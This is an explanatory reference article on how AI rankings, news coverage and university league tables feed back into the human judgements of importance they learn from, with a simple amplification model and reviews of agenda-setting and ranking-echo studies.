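# How AI systems shape the human judgements of importance they are trained on

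## What the loop is and how it can enlarge a small error

Search engines, news feeds and chatbots learn what to put first from records of human judgement, such as articles, citations, ratings and votes on answers. People who read the output may change their minds about what matters, and developers may train the next system on what those people then write and rate. Researchers call this a human–AI feedback loop. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in recommender systems, the programs that suggest videos, products or routes. Users' choices supply the training data, the trained system influences the next choices, and those choices are used in the next round of training.

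News Minimalist, a news service run by one software engineer, contains about half of such a loop. It uses Gemini, Google's language model, to score some 30,000 articles a day for significance on a scale from 0 to 10. Sport, entertainment and small local news usually score below 3, and the free feed carries only stories above 5.5, about ten a week. The loop would be complete if readers saw each score, rated the story's importance themselves, and their ratings trained the next version, though the service's description mentions no such step. If the first version scored election stories slightly higher than readers would on their own, some readers would move their ratings a little towards its scores. The next version would learn from those raised ratings, and if it had the same tendency to score too high, its scores would be higher still. How far the scores climbed would depend on how closely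 readers followed them, and would be hard to predict from the size of the first error.

### Importance has no instrument reading

An importance judgement is a person's view of how much an event, issue, work or topic matters compared with others. A forecaster who overestimates tomorrow's temperature will discover the error from a thermometer, whose reading doesn't depend on what anyone expected, but no instrument measures importance in this way.

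The founder of News Minimalist tries to avoid this by treating importance as subjective (the health of one's own family is important) and significance as objective, depending on how much an event affects humanity as a whole. But his score combines estimates of seven factors, including scale, novelty and positivity, and somebody had to choose the weights. He gave positivity a weight of one twentieth to offset the negativity of news coverage. He reports that this small weight makes a large difference among stories scoring above 5. Without it they are mostly wars and natural disasters, while with it more scientific discoveries and technical advances appear, and no measurement could determine which list is right.

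Asking several people does not give a stable measure of importance either. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots) could pick out leads for reporters. Three of the researchers rated the newsworthiness of 75 uses of AI in newsrooms from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.034 to 0.290, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In its standard form, kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 1 against a 5, so these figures may overstate the disagreement. Still, agreement was low for three colleagues who knew the same narrow beat. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), a study that scored news articles on editorial values, found that human raters agreed strongly on which articles showed analytical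 rigour but disagreed widely about how forward-looking many articles were.

AI systems get their rankings of importance most often from text. Writers give more space to what they find important and put it nearer the top, so a model that learns to predict text also learns patterns of salience, meaning how prominent something is in a text, an answer or a person's mind. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models by having them summarise documents at controlled lengths and checking which questions each summary could still answer. Content that a model keeps even in a very short summary must rank high for that model. The rankings were largely consistent across model families and sizes but correlated only weakly with what human readers found salient.

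Developers can also train on labels, which are scores that people assign to examples for that purpose, or on feedback from users. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes how upvotes and downvotes train a model to prioritise certain outputs. Unlike old newspaper archives, user feedback arrives after the user has seen what the system produced.

### The outward link and the return link

The loop exists only where two links hold. The outward link is the effect of a system's output on people's judgements, and the return link is the use of people's judgements in the next system's training data. News Minimalist may well change what its subscribers think is important, but it lacks the return link because, by its own account, its small model learns to copy a larger model's scores and doesn't learn from readers' opinions. A firm that collected fresh ratings every month from people who had never used its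 product would have the return link but lack the outward one, because the product would not have influenced their ratings.

Many processes called feedback loops differ from the one this report describes. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort loops by the part of the process that a system's decision affects. In an individual feedback loop, the decision changes the person, as when recommended articles shift a reader's political opinion. In a machine learning (ML) model feedback loop, the decision determines which cases enter the training data. For instance, a lender learns about repayment only from applicants who received loans, which can badly bias its next model without changing anyone's mind. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) uses this classification and deals mainly with ML model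 loops, so its findings are more relevant to skewed data than to changed preferences. Pagan and colleagues also point out that the time a user spends on an item depends on what the system suggested, whether or not the user's interests have changed. If election stories get more clicks after a feed moves them to the top, their new position may explain the entire increase.

Experiments on product ratings show the outward link clearly. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*, ran three laboratory experiments, two of which had people rate television programmes straight after watching them. The rating that a recommender had shown acted as an anchor (people tend to judge an uncertain quantity by starting from a value they have already seen and adjusting too little), and viewers' own ratings moved towards it. The size of the shift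 depended on how reliable the recommender seemed. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes the effect on the return link, where the shifted ratings "contaminate inputs of recommender systems" and make later recommendations worse. Liking a programme differs from thinking an event important, and the longest record of the outward link for importance comes from research on newspapers and their readers.

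Several papers claim that the full loop occurs with language models. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) says that biased outputs shape human decisions, which in turn affect the text and feedback used to train the next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) adds that repeated rounds could entrench false beliefs. Observing the loop directly is much harder. Pedreschi and colleagues say it would require records, for every round, of what the system recommended, how users reacted, and how the developer retrained the system on those reactions. Existing data usually record users' choices without the recommendations that preceded them, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their systems.

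### A simple model of the loop

Some arithmetic helps to show when a small error stays small. The model here is this reference's own illustration, and it describes no particular product. Take one topic and score its importance from 0 to 100. Let *v* be the score people would give if the system did not exist, *m* the system's score, and *h* the score people give after seeing *m*. Then

h = (1 − a)v + a·m

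where *a* is the influence strength, the fraction of a change in the system's score that reappears in people's own. At *a* = 0 people ignore the system, and at *a* = 1 they repeat it. The next system learns from *h*, but imperfectly, with a constant error *e*:

m′ = h + e

Suppose the first system learned from people whom no system had influenced. Its score is too high by *e*. People take on part of that, *a·e*, and the second system learns their raised score and adds its own error, which puts it too high by *e* + *a·e*. The third is too high by *e* + *a·e* + *a*²*e*, and so on. Each addition is smaller than the one before as long as *a* lies between 0 and 1, so the scores approach a resting point, where a new round changes nothing. Call the system's score there m*. Setting both *m* and *m′* equal to it gives

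m* = (1 − a)v + a·m* + e

and therefore

m* = v + e/(1 − a)

After many rounds, the error is 1/(1 − *a*) times as large as it was after one round. This multiple is the amplification factor. With *e* = 2 points, the final error is 2.5 points at *a* = 0.2 and 20 points at *a* = 0.9.

Psychologists measure something very close to *a*, called the "weight of advice". In their experiments, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. The weight of advice is the revision divided by the distance between the adviser's estimate and the person's first one, which is the ratio we get by solving the first equation for *a*. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards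 those with a neutral description and 48% towards those who seemed good. The table applies these values and the two above to an error of 2 points.

| Influence strength *a* | System's error, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | At rest | Shift in people's own scores at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.32 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
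| 0.37 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.48 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 |

At the strengths of influence that Bailey and colleagues report, the loop less than doubles the error. The 20-point result requires an influence far above any of their averages, so it illustrates how steeply the formula rises near *a* = 1 and is not a forecast. Their experiments may also be a poor guide to a news feed, because they record one revision made minutes after one piece of advice, while a feed repeats its ranking every day. They do suggest that people rely more on advice for subjective estimates than for objective ones, at least when the adviser is described neutrally. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning that a mean of about 0.3 may come from a mixture of strategies, with few people actually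 moving 30% of the way toward the advice.

In every row, the system's error in the last two columns exceeds the shift in people's scores by 2 points. An auditor who compared the system with its present users would find the same 2-point discrepancy whether *a* was 0.2 or 0.9, although at 0.9 both the system and its users had moved a long way from *v*.

Similar algebra appears in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which studies models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict, as when a bank expects a default, charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. In one of the paper's examples, a coin's bias depends on an observable feature, with strength μ, and on the model's own prediction, with strength ε. With repeated retraining, the model's coefficient settles at μ/(1 − ε). The denominator has the same form as in the loop described here,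 but the loop in the coin example enlarges a real signal. The loop described here enlarges only the mistake, because people's own view keeps a weight of 1 − *a*.

### What the model assumes

The model's most important assumption is that *v* exists and stays fixed. Whether people have any view of importance that is independent of what they read is a question for the later discussion of distortion. Even if *v* exists, keeping it fixed is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that people start each round from the score they gave last time, so that the previous *h* replaces *v*. Their scores then have no resting point and rise by *a·e* every round. At *a* = 0.2 and *e* = 2, that is only 0.4 points a round, but 40 points after a hundred rounds. Weak influence is harmless in the original model because people keep returning to *v*. Without a fixed *v*, weak influence slows the rise but does not limit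 it.

Pagan and colleagues simulated a case like this. Each simulated user's interest in an item was a weighted mix of their previous interest and the recommended content, and the recommender retrained after each round. Users who began with high interest got the item more often and became more interested, while those who began with low interest got it less often and became less interested, until the two groups settled at opposite ends of the scale.

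The result also depends on whether the error *e* is constant. In the test by Hagar and colleagues, all five models scored newsworthiness higher on average than the human raters did, which looks like a steady *e*. But when they ran one of the models for a week on live news, its average score was 3.27, below the 3.47 average of the reporter who checked a sample. Errors that change sign at random from one version to the next partly cancel. At *a* = 0.9, their typical size grows by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 10 for an error that always has the same sign.

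The straight-line form of the first equation has some support, since Adomavicius and colleagues found that the anchoring effect was linear over the range they tested. The model also assumes that every rater sees the score and that every new system learns only from the latest ratings. If half the raters never saw the score, the average influence would halve. Some people might even react against the system, and if *a* is negative, the final error is smaller than *e*. The error also takes time to reach its resting point. At *a* = 0.9, it needs 22 rounds to get nine tenths of the way there, which is five months for a service that retrains weekly and two decades for one that retrains once a year.

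### Training on AI-generated text

A better-known worry is that models train on the output of earlier models. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) discusses this separately from the loop through human behaviour. AI-generated text spreads across the web, developers collect it as training data, and errors can compound from one generation of models to the next. Such data can degrade a model in some circumstances, but it was also central to building DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that works through problems in steps.

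The error can grow even if no human judgement changes. If a share *s* of the training text comes from the previous system and the rest from people whom it has not influenced, the next system learns (1 − *s*)*v* + *s·m* + *e*. This is the earlier model with *s* in place of *a*, and it settles at *v* + *e*/(1 − *s*). Researchers therefore cannot tell the two processes apart from the system's scores alone. They can do so from people's scores, which stay at *v* if the error grows through the training text and move if it grows through human judgement.

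Kolt and colleagues note that people who label data sometimes hand the task to an AI model, and sometimes do it themselves after using AI has influenced them. Labels of the first kind are machine output submitted as a person's work. A filter that removed every machine-written sentence from the training data would still leave in the second kind, because those labels are sincere human judgements.

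## News media and what the public considers important

A newspaper ranks stories as well as reporting them. Readers see which story leads the front page and how much space each one gets, and they may conclude that the bigger stories matter more. Researchers call this effect agenda-setting, in which people come to think an issue more important the more a source covers it. The political scientist Bernard Cohen distinguished it from persuasion in 1963, writing that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. Agenda-setting is the outward link with editors in place of an AI system, and researchers have had more than fifty years to test it.

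### The Chapel Hill study

The first test took place during the 1968 US presidential campaign. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw compared the issues that voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered most important with the issues in the news that reached them. They drew names at random from the voter lists of five precincts and interviewed 100 people who had not yet definitely decided how to vote, because undecided voters seemed most open to campaign news. Interviewers asked them to name what they saw as the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying.

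A pretest had shown that almost all the town's political news came from nine sources: four newspapers from nearby Durham and Raleigh, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. Coders sorted the coverage and the voters' answers into the same 15 categories and counted major items separately from minor ones. A television story was major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was one of the first three, and a newspaper story was major if, for instance, it led the front page.

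The correlation between the media's emphasis and the voters' judgements was 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor items, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper's tables list only five main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), so these figures are based on very few data points. Correlations with single outlets varied much more, from 0.30 to 0.96 for major items.

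McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were merely following the news about their own candidate. They made 24 comparisons using the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate. In 18, the voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their own side.

This evidence doesn't show who influenced whom, and McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting. Coverage may have changed the voters' priorities, but editors may also have picked stories to suit what readers already cared about, or editors and voters may have reacted separately to the same events, such as the war in Vietnam. In the simple model above, the correlation between *m* and *h* could be perfect even at *a* = 0 if the editors had matched *v*.

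McCombs and Shaw thought it unlikely that editors had followed the voters, because other studies had found a wide gap between the news values of journalists and those of their audiences, and because none of the nine news sources came from Chapel Hill itself. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since editors of a national newspaper could follow their readers across the country and still match Chapel Hill voters if the town shared the national mood. McCombs and Shaw also argued against the explanation that voters and the media were responding separately to the same events, because voters had hardly any way to follow a campaign except through the media. This argument is convincing for campaign speeches but less so for crime or taxes, which people also notice for themselves.

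### Newscasts edited for an experiment

Some later researchers tracked news coverage and public concern over time. According to the review in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982), these studies had mixed results but did better than those that looked at a single point in time. Timing alone still cannot rule out the possibility that the same event affected both the press and the public. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder therefore ran experiments in which they controlled the news people saw.

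Researchers paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to watch the evening news at Yale University on four consecutive days, supposedly for research on how the public evaluates news programmes. The participants believed they were watching recordings of the previous evening's broadcast, but the researchers had spliced in older stories about one national problem. Participants rated the importance of several problems the day before the first broadcast and the day after the last.

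In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw no defence stories. In the second, in February 1981, three groups of 14 or 15 people each saw repeated stories about one problem (defence, pollution or inflation), and the researchers removed stories about the other two. The table gives the change in rated importance on an index from 4 to 20. Each figure is the difference between the final rating and the rating predicted from the first one.

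| Problem | Viewers who saw stories about it | Other viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, first experiment | +0.90 | −0.79 |
| Defence, second experiment | +0.76 | −0.44 and −0.34 |
| Pollution | +1.53 | −0.71 and −0.23 |
| Inflation | +0.11 | −0.11 and −0.06 |

The effects for defence and pollution were statistically significant. Among viewers who saw stories about it, pollution rose from fifth to second place out of eight problems. Defence rose from sixth to second in the first experiment and from sixth to fourth in the second. Inflation did not move, and Iyengar and colleagues suggested afterwards that it had almost no room to rise, because participants had rated it 18.5 out of 20 on average before seeing any newscasts.

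Viewers who remembered more of the stories did not change their views more. Those who had argued with the stories in their heads, for example by objecting that a report on toxic waste was overdone, changed least. They tended to know more about politics. The newscasts also affected how viewers judged the president, Jimmy Carter. In the second experiment, the correlation between ratings of his defence record and of his overall performance was 0.88 among viewers of the defence stories and 0.53 among the others. Iyengar and colleagues use the term priming for this effect, in which people give more weight to an issue in the news when they evaluate a politician. The evidence for priming was less consistent in the first experiment.

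The groups were small, and the evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests because the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions, not individuals, to each condition. The 44 people in the second experiment came from only nine independently assigned groups. The researchers measured the effect one day after the last broadcast but not later. They also compared concentrated coverage with none at all, whereas competing news outlets usually differ by much less. The results can't be converted into an influence strength *a*, because airtime is measured in minutes, not on the viewers' scale. Still, the researchers assigned stories to sessions at random, so in this case the change in importance followed the coverage.

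### One coin toss for the whole country

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, reached an audience that did not know it was in a study, unlike people who watch television in a university office. After three years of preparation, they worked with 48 mostly small news outlets, many of them progressive, such as *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine* and *Truthout*. Some took part only in trial runs.

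For each experiment, the researchers chose one of 11 policy areas:

- race, immigration and refugees
- jobs and education policy
- climate, water, food policy and domestic energy production
- abortion and reproductive rights

A group of two to five outlets then agreed on a narrower subject within the area, and each wrote roughly one article on it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on the area and tossed a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish in. In the other week, the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject.

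The articles could reach anyone in the United States, and readers could pass them on to people who had not seen them. The researchers therefore treated the whole country as a single subject and counted each pair of weeks as one experiment. They ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. In the publication weeks, the outlets carried an average of 10.66 articles on the policy area, compared with 7.72 in the other weeks.

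King and colleagues estimate that these three extra articles increased the number of Twitter posts about the policy area over the week by 13,166, or about 62.7% of an average day's volume. Spread over the six days they measured, this is about 10% a day. Only about 570 of the extra posts were about the articles' narrow subject, so a few stories about one aspect of an issue seem to have prompted discussion of the whole issue.

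Because the week was chosen by coin flip, the editors could not have been following a rise in public interest. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. To save money, the researchers added experiments one at a time until the results met a preset standard of statistical significance, which can bias the estimate upward. They say a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to about twice the estimate. They ran the experiments only in quiet weeks and note that effects may be larger at other times.

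However, somebody may post about immigration without considering it any more important than before, and may only be replying to a friend. King and colleagues also found that the balance of posted opinion shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the position taken in the articles, but they caution that this does not show that any individual changed their mind, since different people may have spoken up. The posts still matter for the loop, because a developer who used that week's posts to estimate public priorities would find the issue more prominent, whether or not anyone's priorities had changed.

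### True and false stories at Focus Online

A more recent study, *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (2025), seems to point the other way. Anand, King and colleagues worked with Focus Online, a German news site that reaches about 45% of the country's adult internet users each month. They ran four experiments, on crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, each with 3,251 to 4,296 readers.

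Readers who agreed to take part browsed a copy of the usual homepage that the researchers controlled. Some saw a true story at the top left, for example that recorded crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row. Others saw a false version in which it had risen. Two other groups saw the true and false versions, respectively, at the top right as sponsored content (which outsiders pay to place) from a fictitious outlet. As soon as a reader tried to scroll or click, the page closed and three questions appeared. The researchers then explained the experiment and corrected the false reports.

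The stories had a large effect on factual knowledge. Of the readers who saw the true story about crime in the news section, 68.5% said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one, a difference of 33.3 percentage points. When the stories appeared as sponsored content, the difference was 23.7 points. But the stories had almost no effect on how safe readers felt walking alone after dark, or on whether they wanted facial recognition in public places. For the other three topics, Anand and colleagues also found clear effects on knowledge and almost none on attitudes or policy preferences.

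The researchers did not ask how much crime matters, and their main comparison could not have isolated an effect of prominence. Readers of the true story and readers of the false one both saw a short item about crime in the same position on the page. If the item's presence had made crime seem more important, it would have done so in both groups, and the difference between them would not have shown the effect. To test agenda-setting, the researchers would have needed to ask about importance and include a group whose homepage had no crime story.

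The experiments therefore limit claims about persuasion more than claims about salience. Reading one story once did not change what readers wanted from their government, at least in the first few minutes. This is compatible with the New Haven results and roughly what Cohen would have expected.

### Editors also follow their readers

Readers also influence newspapers. Online editors can use tools such as Chartbeat to see how many people click on each story, and rearrange the homepage accordingly. In *Audience Clicks and News Placement*, Lee, Lewis and Powers followed three US newspaper sites. WAN-IFRA, a newspaper trade association, identifies them as the sites of the *New York Times*, the *New York Post* and the *Daily News*. Clicks affected where editors later placed stories, and the effect grew stronger during the day. For *The life and death of political news*, researchers captured the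 front pages of five British news outlets every 15 minutes for six weeks. Lamot and Van Aelst (2019), in *Beaten by Chartbeat?*, report that the study found the most-read articles were less likely to disappear from the homepage.

Studies of whether clicks influence editors face the same difficulty as the Chapel Hill study. A major event may attract clicks and also keep its place on the page because editors think it important, without either causing the other. Lamot and Van Aelst avoided this problem with an experiment. They asked 136 political journalists in Belgium to arrange five invented headlines on a homepage, and showed some of them invented traffic figures. Journalists placed headlines with rising traffic higher and those with falling traffic lower. The effect was not significant for hard news (news about public affairs), and whether a headline was negative mattered more than its traffic.

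The British study, by contrast, found a similar effect for hard and soft news. Most of the Belgian participants were reporters answering a survey, and they may have given the answer their profession approves of. Newsroom policies also differ. A researcher interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton said that some newspapers advise journalists to avoid click data, while others, such as Gawker, paid them for clicks.

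Owners influence the homepage too. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) compared pairs of outlets owned by the same company with pairs whose owners the researchers had shuffled at random. Outlets with the same owner had about 40 times as much shared information in their front-page placement and about 20 times as much in their choice of events.

Clicks on a homepage, like clicks in a feed, partly reflect where a story was placed, so high traffic is a poor sign of importance. In the experiments behind *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026), an article's predicted chance of being clicked was about two and a half times as high at the top of a list as at the bottom. Showing a high number of likes had at least as large an effect. Lee, Lewis and Powers found no overall effect of placement on later clicks, but placement may affect clicks immediately and have little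 effect in the next period.

Developers have begun to train AI systems on records of both editors' choices and readers' clicks. *NewsHomepages* (2025) uses the position and size of articles on homepages to model which stories editors consider more important. If editors have already moved stories in response to clicks, the model will learn some of the audience's behaviour as if it were editorial judgement. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) trains language models on real clicks so that editors can test the wording of a headline before publication. The paper warns that the same model could be used to optimise clickbait, since it predicts what people will click on rather than what is good for them.

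## University rankings that change the reputation surveys they are built from

Publishers of university rankings ask academics which universities are best, combine the answers with other data, publish the ranking, and ask again the next year. By then the academics may have read the ranking. The formula for the ranking includes their judgements, with no AI system involved. News editors, by contrast, may watch what readers click on, but they don't compute the front page from a survey of what readers think important. Because the publishers of university rankings print scores every year, researchers can check whether the rankings also influence the academics' judgements.

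### Three years of the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking

The *Times Higher Education Supplement* (THES), a British weekly, published its first world university ranking in 2004. A worldwide survey of academics, called peer review, made up 40% of each university's score. Research citations and the ratio of staff to students counted for 20% each, employers' ratings for 10%, and the shares of foreign staff and foreign students for 5% each. Each academic surveyed listed up to 30 universities they considered leaders in their own broad area, such as medicine or social science.

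*Anchoring effects in world university rankings* (Bowman and Bastedo, 2010) followed 197 universities through the THES rankings of 2004, 2005 and 2006. The academics who answered the first survey could not have seen a THES ranking, because none existed yet. Their answers come close to the uninfluenced score *v* in the simple model above, although some may have seen a rival ranking published by Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2003.

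A university with a high rank in 2004 will probably have a good reputation in 2005, if only because it already had one in 2004. To separate the effect of rank from that of earlier reputation, Bowman and Bastedo used a cross-lagged model, which uses rank and reputation in one year to predict each of them in a later year. The path from rank to later reputation compares universities that started with the same reputation but different ranks, and the path from reputation to later rank compares universities that started with the same rank but different reputations. A coefficient of .35 on the first path means that a university one standard deviation higher in the 2004 ranking had a reputation .35 standard deviations higher in 2005, other things in the model being equal.

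| Path | 2004 to 2005 | 2004 to 2006 | 2005 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank to later reputation | .35 | .20 | .01 (not significant) |
| Reputation to later rank | −.08 (not significant) | −.08 (not significant) | −.34 |
| Reputation to later reputation | .52 | .55 | .72 |

The 2004 ranking predicted reputation in both later years, but the 2005 ranking did not predict reputation in 2006. Bowman and Bastedo conclude that "rankings drive reputation, not the other way around". The second half of that claim is too strong, since reputation makes up 40% of the score and must affect the rank. Their model includes that effect as a separate path from reputation to rank within the same year. The near-zero coefficients in the second row therefore mean only that earlier reputation does not help predict rank once the model includes current reputation, though they also make it less likely that the .35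 coefficient is a by-product of the overlap between the two measures.

### Whether the first ranking acted as an anchor

Bowman and Bastedo attribute the pattern to anchoring, the effect that also moved viewers' ratings of television programmes. They describe a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who spun a wheel of fortune built to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, and then guessed the percentage. The average guess was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. The 55-point difference on the wheel moved the average guess by 20 points, an influence strength of about .36, even though the wheel's number was unrelated to the answer.

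Anchoring affects experts too, including judges passing sentence and estate agents valuing houses. One explanation is that an anchor brings to mind facts that agree with it. An academic who has seen Berkeley near the top of a list may think of its strengths and so be more likely to name it in the survey. On this account, the first ranking matters most because readers had no earlier list to compare it with, while the second mainly shows them who has gone up or down. Bowman and Bastedo add that reputations became more stable after the first year (.72 against .52), as we would expect if the first ranking had settled people's opinions.

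Other explanations are possible, because the ranks were not assigned at random and the model includes no measure of changes in quality. A university might have ranked above its reputation in 2004 because its research had improved, and academics might then have noticed the research without looking at the ranking. But this doesn't easily explain why they would have stopped noticing a year later.

Noise in the first survey is a more serious alternative to anchoring. If the 2004 survey measured reputation only roughly, the overall rank would help to predict the 2005 survey even if no academic had seen the ranking, because good universities also tend to do well on citations and employers' ratings. A rough first survey would also explain why reputations looked less stable between 2004 and 2005. If the later surveys were more precise, the overall rank would have improved predictions less. Three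 years of data can't distinguish noise from anchoring.

The yearly reputation scores are also partly reconstructed. THES pooled its surveys, so the score it published in 2005 included answers from 2004. For a university with published scores of 70 and then 75, Bowman and Bastedo estimated the score from the 2005 answers alone as 2 × 75 − 70 = 80. This assumes that equal numbers of academics answered each year, though they think the later surveys were probably slightly larger. If 60% of the pooled answers had come from 2005, that year's score would have been 78.3, and the estimate would have overstated the change from 2004 by a fifth. For 2006 they had to triple one published score and subtract twice another, which magnified any inaccuracy in the published scores further.

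The model for 2005 to 2006 depends most on these reconstructions, and it also contains the odd coefficient of −.34, which implies that a better reputation led to a worse rank. Bowman and Bastedo traced this to a suppressor effect, which can occur when two predictors are so closely related that one takes a negative coefficient to offset the other. The path disappeared when they removed the 2006 reputation scores. Their explanation is reasonable, but the claim that later rankings add little depends on the .01 from the same model.

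### Oberlin and the *U.S. News* rankings

When the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* published its first ranking of American colleges in 1983, it used only a survey of reputation, and Oberlin College in Ohio came fifth among liberal arts colleges. From 1988 the magazine added statistics on students and resources, and Oberlin fell out of the top ten. Bastedo and Bowman (2009), in *The U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, describe how Oberlin's reputation among other colleges then fell towards its new rank, although the college had changed little.

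To find out whether this was typical, they took the top 25 liberal arts colleges and the top 25 national universities of 1989 and looked at their reputations in 2006. They controlled for reputation in 1989 and for changes in graduation rates, selectivity, teaching resources and finances. The 1989 rank still predicted reputation in 2006, with a coefficient of .49 for the colleges and .22 for the universities (with the sign reversed, because rank 1 is the best). Reputation in 1989 did not predict rank in 2006.

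The influence seems to have weakened gradually, at least in the United States. Among liberal arts colleges, the coefficient was .40 from 1989 to 1995 and .27 from 1995 to 2000, and after 2000 it was no longer significant. This pattern fits rather poorly with anchoring on the first list, because *U.S. News* had been ranking colleges for 12 years by 1995, and that year's ranking still predicted later reputations.

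Bastedo and Bowman also studied a larger group of institutions, which the magazine sorted into tiers. Colleges in the second and third tiers in 1992 had worse reputations in 2000 than first-tier colleges that had started with the same reputation. Fourth-tier colleges did not, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that little-known colleges benefited merely from appearing in a national ranking, but they did not test this directly.

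### Law schools and the echo effect

*U.S. News* also ranks law schools every year, and surveys both law professors and practising lawyers about them. Stake, in *The Interplay Between Law School Rankings, Reputations, and Resource Allocation* (2006), describes an echo effect, in which the ranking published in spring influences the answers to the magazine's autumn survey. He argues that the effect should fade as a school's reputation catches up with its overall rank. In his example, a school stands 15th for reputation and 9th overall in the second year, 11th and 8th in the third, and 8th on both in the fourth. Once the two match, the ranking can't move the reputation any further, even if professors follow it closely.

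Stake tested this on rankings from 1990 to 2004 by comparing the gap between a school's reputation rank and its overall rank with the change in its reputation rank a year later. In the early years, reputation among professors closed about 10% of the gap each year (a coefficient of .102). From 1997 it closed about 3%, which was not significantly different from zero. Over the whole period, it closed 20% of the gap each year for the 17 schools at the top in 1990 and 4.5% for the rest. These percentages correspond to the influence strength *a* in the version of the model where people start from last year's opinion rather than a fixed *v*. If a school's overall rank did not change, its reputation would close half the gap in about six years at 10% and about three at 20%.

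Lawyers showed the opposite trend, with a weak effect at first and a stronger one later. Stake's explanation is that students who had used the ranking to choose a law school became lawyers and joined the group the magazine surveyed.

Chance could account for part of his result. If a school happens to do badly in one survey, the gap widens, and when its reputation recovers the next year, the ranking can seem to have caused the recovery. Stake and Alexeev (2015) re-examined the question in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, using data up to 2013 and a statistical method designed for scores that depend heavily on their own past values. They again found that a school's overall score influenced its later reputation among professors and lawyers, but this time most of the evidence came from schools that had never been in the top 40. They suggest, as an explanation,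 that professors already had firm views of the leading schools. They warn, however, that their method is unreliable for small groups, and the top group had only 52 schools.

The timing of the survey strengthens their case. *U.S. News* surveys professors and lawyers in autumn, after the other data for the spring ranking are fixed. A large donation in winter might improve a school's reputation the following autumn, but it would come too late to affect the spring ranking, so it could not make that ranking appear to have caused the improvement.

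The effect in any one year is small. A school would have to gain about 17 points in its overall score, roughly one standard deviation, to raise its reputation among professors by 0.1 on a five-point scale the next year. A gain of about 6 points would have the same effect over five years if the school kept it. Schools that rose also attracted students with better scores on the law school admission test. The researchers found no effect on graduates' starting salaries, perhaps because employers can judge graduates for themselves in interviews and internships.

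Other researchers doubt that the rankings changed much. Richard Schmalbeck found in 1998 that law schools' reputations were stable and did not follow their ranks, though Stake and Alexeev consider his data too limited. According to the ABA Journal's *Jockeying for position by law schools predated US News rankings*, three law professors found little movement between the levels of the law school hierarchy since the 1920s. Rankings could still be influencing reputations, because that influence can keep schools in place as well as move them. The measured effects also come from an older ranking formula, and Frye and Ryan report in the *Indiana Law Journal* that later changes made law school ranks more volatile.

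### How an echo removes information

In the simple model, the loop enlarged a constant error. In a ranking with several ingredients, it can instead make one of them redundant. Let *R* be a university's reputation score, *Q* its score on all the other data, and *w* the weight of reputation. The overall score is then *wR* + (1 − *w*)*Q*. If academics move a fraction *a* of the way from last year's opinion towards the overall score, the new reputation is

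R′ = (1 − a)R + a[wR + (1 − w)Q]

and therefore

R′ − Q = [1 − a(1 − w)](R − Q)

With the THES weight of .4 and an *a* of .1, the difference between reputation and the other data shrinks by 6% a year and halves in about 11 years. Some of the difference would remain if academics kept returning to an independent view. Otherwise, the survey results eventually match the other data, though the published formula still gives the survey 40% of the weight.

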